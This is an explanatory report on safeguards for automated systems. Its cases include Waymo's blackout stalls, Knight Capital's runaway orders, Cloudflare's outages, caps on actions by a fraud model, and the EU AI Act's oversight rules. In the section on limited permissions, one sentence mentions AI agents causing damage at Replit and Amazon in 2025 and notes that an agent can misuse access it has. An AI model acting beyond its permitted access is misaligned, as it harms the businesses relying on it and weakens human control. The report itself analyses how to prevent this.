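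Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, although Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency, reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. It also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

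A team that is large enough on ordinary days can fall far behind when one event affects many cars at once. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, eight cars need help at once, and 17 employees are enough more than 99% of the time. If a blackout raises the rate to 10% for every car, an average of 80 cars need help at once.

Delays can also create more requests for help, because a stopped car obstructs the cars behind it and they may get stuck too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so employees might have to free particular cars first. Smith also suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

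According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times during the blackout and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because cars already on the road still had to leave it. The agency acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

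Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and it says they worked in smaller outages. It has since given the cars information about regional blackouts so that they ask for help less often. This has a drawback, because the confirmations were meant to prevent unsafe crossings. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also described a new system for prioritizing problems, but according to the SFCTA it declined to disclose how many remote staff it has per car. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge how large a surge the company could handle.

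Critics argued that Waymo should have been prepared. "This is not an edge case," said Missy Cummings, a former federal road-safety adviser, in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), noting that California loses power all the time. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, feared similar trouble in an earthquake and recommended disaster drills. Some experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connections, but Waymo later attributed the delays to the number of requests. The SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet. Waymo replied to the regulator that its cars had handled the vast majority of situations successfully and that the incident did not call for new rules.

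The fixes for blackouts do not cover every event that affects many cars at once. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that cars stuck in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked roads for hours. According to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo issued a recall in November 2026, carried out as a software update, because its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

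A company that uses abstention also has to decide what happens while a case waits. A stopped car can hold up a whole street, affecting many more people than the one customer inconvenienced by a held payment. Smith says a car should arguably have a lower official automation rating if it waits for help in an active traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not.

### Caps on the number and value of actions

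A cap on automatic actions limits the damage even when nobody knows the cause. Suppose the payment company limits its software to 350 blocks an hour, about one and a half times the usual 229. Wrongful blocks then can't cost more than £1,750 an hour, whatever goes wrong with the scores. A monthly cap on home purchases would similarly have limited Zillow's losses in 2021, whether the model or the managers' overlays had set the prices too high.

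A cap does not catch small errors. If scores rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, the company makes about 300 blocks an hour, so it never reaches the cap.

A cap can also stop actions the company needs. Suppose a gang raises fraud from 1,000 to 20,000 payments a day and the model still catches half of it. The software tries to block about 620 payments an hour, most of them fraudulent, but the cap allows only 350. If fraud is as common among the payments released as among those blocked, about 4,350 extra frauds get through each day, at a cost of more than £400,000. An engineer could raise the cap, but only after working out that this was an attack and not a fault in the model.

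If the software blocks payments in the order they arrive, then after a rise of half a standard deviation it reaches the cap about 26 minutes into each hour and lets every fraud through for the other 34 minutes. Raising the threshold as the software approaches the cap would work better, because it would keep blocking the highest-scoring payments.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

In 2012, the American share broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of orders that its software sent in about 45 minutes. Knight had position limits, but its software could not enforce them during the incident. The fault was in fixed code, not in a learned model. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings.

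Knight's SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying this code, and nobody checked the work.

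On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer received the signal to stop. While handling 212 customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

Knight had a chance to find the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

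The unwanted trades collected in an account with a limit of $2 million. If they built up at an even pace, the account passed its limit in about a second. But Knight had not linked the limit to any software that could stop orders. Staff had to notice problems themselves, using a monitoring tool that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Staff then tried to reverse the update by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the failure worse, because new orders activated Power Peg on those servers too. The earlier version had seemed safe only because nothing had used the faulty function.

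The SEC also found that Knight had reacted too narrowly to earlier mistakes. In October 2011 the company lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data for real price quotes. Knight changed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### Limits that apply before a trade

A rule that the SEC had adopted in November 2010, known as the market access rule, already required brokers to have automatic limits. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to stop an order before it reaches the market if:

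- it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit;
- its price or size is outside set bounds, either for one order or over a short period;
- it appears to duplicate another order.

The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. In the first case brought under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013), and its trading loss was about 38 times that amount.

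Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but had no adequate check between SMARS and the market. The fraud company would make the same mistake if it tested the model's inputs carefully but did not count the resulting blocks. An independent program should therefore count actions at the last point before they take effect.

The evidence that such limits work comes mainly from individual events, such as the five-second trading pause in 2010, after which prices steadied. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so the technology was available to it. But limits on each firm can't prevent a crash in which many firms sell at once while each stays within its own limit.

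### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged release, a company applies a change to a small share of its traffic, checks the results and then extends the change to more traffic. Knight installed its new code over several days but apparently learned little, because the exchange programme that would use the code had not yet started. A staged release helps only if the change is used at each stage and a person or program measures the effects.

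Before its outage in November 2025, Cloudflare released software in stages. New versions went first to its employees' traffic, then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. If a measure of the service's health worsened, the system automatically restored the previous version. Configuration changes had no such protection and could reach 90% of the network's servers within seconds. The outages in November and December 2025 both began with a configuration change.

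In 2026 Cloudflare finished extending staged release and automatic reversal to configuration changes, including data files like the one that caused the November outage. It also began to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so that a bad change to one copy does not affect the others. According to the company, the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system reversed it. This is plausible because the crash produced obvious errors, but the fault has not recurred to test the claim.

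Wrong decisions are harder to catch in a small trial than crashes are. In a one-day trial on 1% of payments, an automatic check would easily detect scores that were half a standard deviation too high. If the scores were only a tenth of a standard deviation too high, the payment company would block about 71 payments instead of 55. The check might miss that difference, because the count typically varies by about seven either way by chance. A check that measured only crashes and response times would miss both errors.

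Staged release also doesn't help when a shift comes from outside, because the company has made no change to reverse. It slows urgent updates too. Both Cloudflare outages began with changes meant to quickly protect customers from attackers, though Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to deploy a change everywhere almost instantly.

### What to do without the model

Software also needs a fallback for when the model or its data is unusable. Cloudflare now prefers to "fail stale", or keep using the last configuration that worked. If that is not available, the system either fails open, letting traffic through with reduced functions, or fails closed, stopping it, depending on which option engineers have chosen for that type of failure. For example, if the bot-detection model can't read a new file, it keeps the old one, and if the old one is missing, it lets visitors through.

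For the payment company, failing stale would mean using yesterday's fraud model if today's did not load. This is usually a good choice, because thieves seldom change all their methods overnight. But if the merchant model's scores doubled in the same update, yesterday's fraud model would process them incorrectly, so engineers would need to restore both models together. An old model also does not fix concept shift, because it was trained on data from conditions that no longer exist.

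If no version of the model is available, the company could allow every payment, block every payment or use a simpler rule. One such rule might block purchases above a certain amount from a new device. Suppose the rule catches 20% of fraud and wrongly blocks 0.2% of legitimate payments. The table compares the costs of missed fraud and wrongful blocks over three hours, with about 125,000 legitimate payments in each case:

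| What the software does | Cost with 125 frauds | Cost with 10,000 frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model as normal | about £9,100 | about £478,000 |
| Uses the simpler rule | about £10,700 | about £761,000 |
| Allows everything | about £11,900 | £950,000 |
| Blocks everything | about £624,000 | about £624,000 |

On an ordinary day, failing open (approving payments unchecked) costs only slightly more than using the model, while failing closed (blocking payments) costs about 50 times as much as failing open. But if thieves discover that the company has stopped checking and send 10,000 fraudulent payments, failing closed becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at about 6,600 frauds in three hours, more than 50 times the normal number. A thief who could make the model crash would therefore benefit from a system that always failed open.

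The better choice can also differ between types of payment. Without a score, the company's best estimate of the risk is the overall fraud rate for that type. For ordinary payments this is 0.1%, well below the 5% threshold for blocking, so the company should allow them. Suppose 1% of large bank transfers are fraudulent, a missed fraud costs £5,000 and a wrongful block costs £20. The threshold for these transfers is then 0.4%, so the company should block them until the model is working again.

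Failing closed can spread a failure to other companies, as it did in the 2010 crash, when many trading programs stopped at once. Failing open could be just as harmful in a system that checks people's identities, because it would let anyone in.

Engineers can read the simpler rule and predict what it will do, but it still fails if it relies on the same broken data as the model, for example if the software can no longer recognise devices. It may also be out of date by the time the company needs it, as Power Peg was. Running the rule regularly on a small share of payments would show whether it still works.

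### Limited permissions and approval

Caps and fallbacks suit systems that repeat one kind of action. A language-model agent can choose among many kinds of action, so companies also limit which tools and records it can reach. Such limits would have prevented the damage at Replit and Amazon in 2025, but an agent can still misuse the access it has.

A company can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. Suppose the agent that handles complaints needs approval for any refund over £50. This stops a mistaken refund of £5,000, but not 10,000 mistaken refunds of £49, which would cost £490,000. The company therefore also needs a limit on total refunds, just as the market access rule covers both single orders and orders over a short period.

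It can be hard to judge which actions are reversible. An employee can take a card off the allow list in seconds, but can't undo what a thief bought with it in the meantime. If the company requires approval for too many actions, employees have another queue to work through and may stop reading the requests. If 99% of the agent's requests are correct, an employee who approves all of them unread will still be right 99% of the time, and may not notice the lapse until a serious mistake gets through.

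Limited permissions can also prevent people from repairing a failure. Cloudflare found that its own security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed in both of its 2025 outages. Some of those tools also depended on services that had failed. Cloudflare has since created backup access routes to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026. Each route needs careful protection because an attacker could try to use it.

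### The European Union's AI Act

Outside share trading, the law is often less specific about safeguards. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to delay them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

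The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's current requirements for human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The article identifies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, as a risk, and requires oversight to match the level of risk. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article sets no minimum number of reviewers for other systems and no maximum waiting time for any system, so a business could appoint trained reviewers and still be unable to handle a surge in cases.

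Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from their interaction with people or other systems. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures. For systems that continue to learn after release, developers must eliminate feedback loops that could produce biased outputs, or reduce the risk as far as possible. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this last requirement covers a model that engineers retrain and release again every month.

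The pre-amendment text of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a business that uses a system to monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the business has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law. The European Union has told the Commission to publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how developers should monitor their systems after release.

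These duties would cover only part of the invented company's chain of models. A presentation by the Bank of Finland lists two high-risk uses in finance: assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt from the credit category. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the exemption applies when fraud detection is the system's main purpose. The lending model would therefore be high-risk, but the fraud model, whose mistakes reach the lending model through the account rating, probably would not be. The lender would still have to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative, which could lead it to examine the rating.

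Compliance may be hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when a person understands a system's limits well enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions.

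### Guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It advises them to check whether each model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

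The guidance also advises banks to consider risks across all their models, including dependencies between models and shared data or assumptions. That would cover a faulty merchant score that affects both fraud checks and lending. The guidance's sections on development, validation and monitoring do not mention feedback loops. It lists overlays, the kind of adjustment that may have enlarged Zillow's losses, among the possible responses to a model that no longer performs well.

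The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. It excludes simple fixed rules, so a program like SMARS would not count as a model. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.
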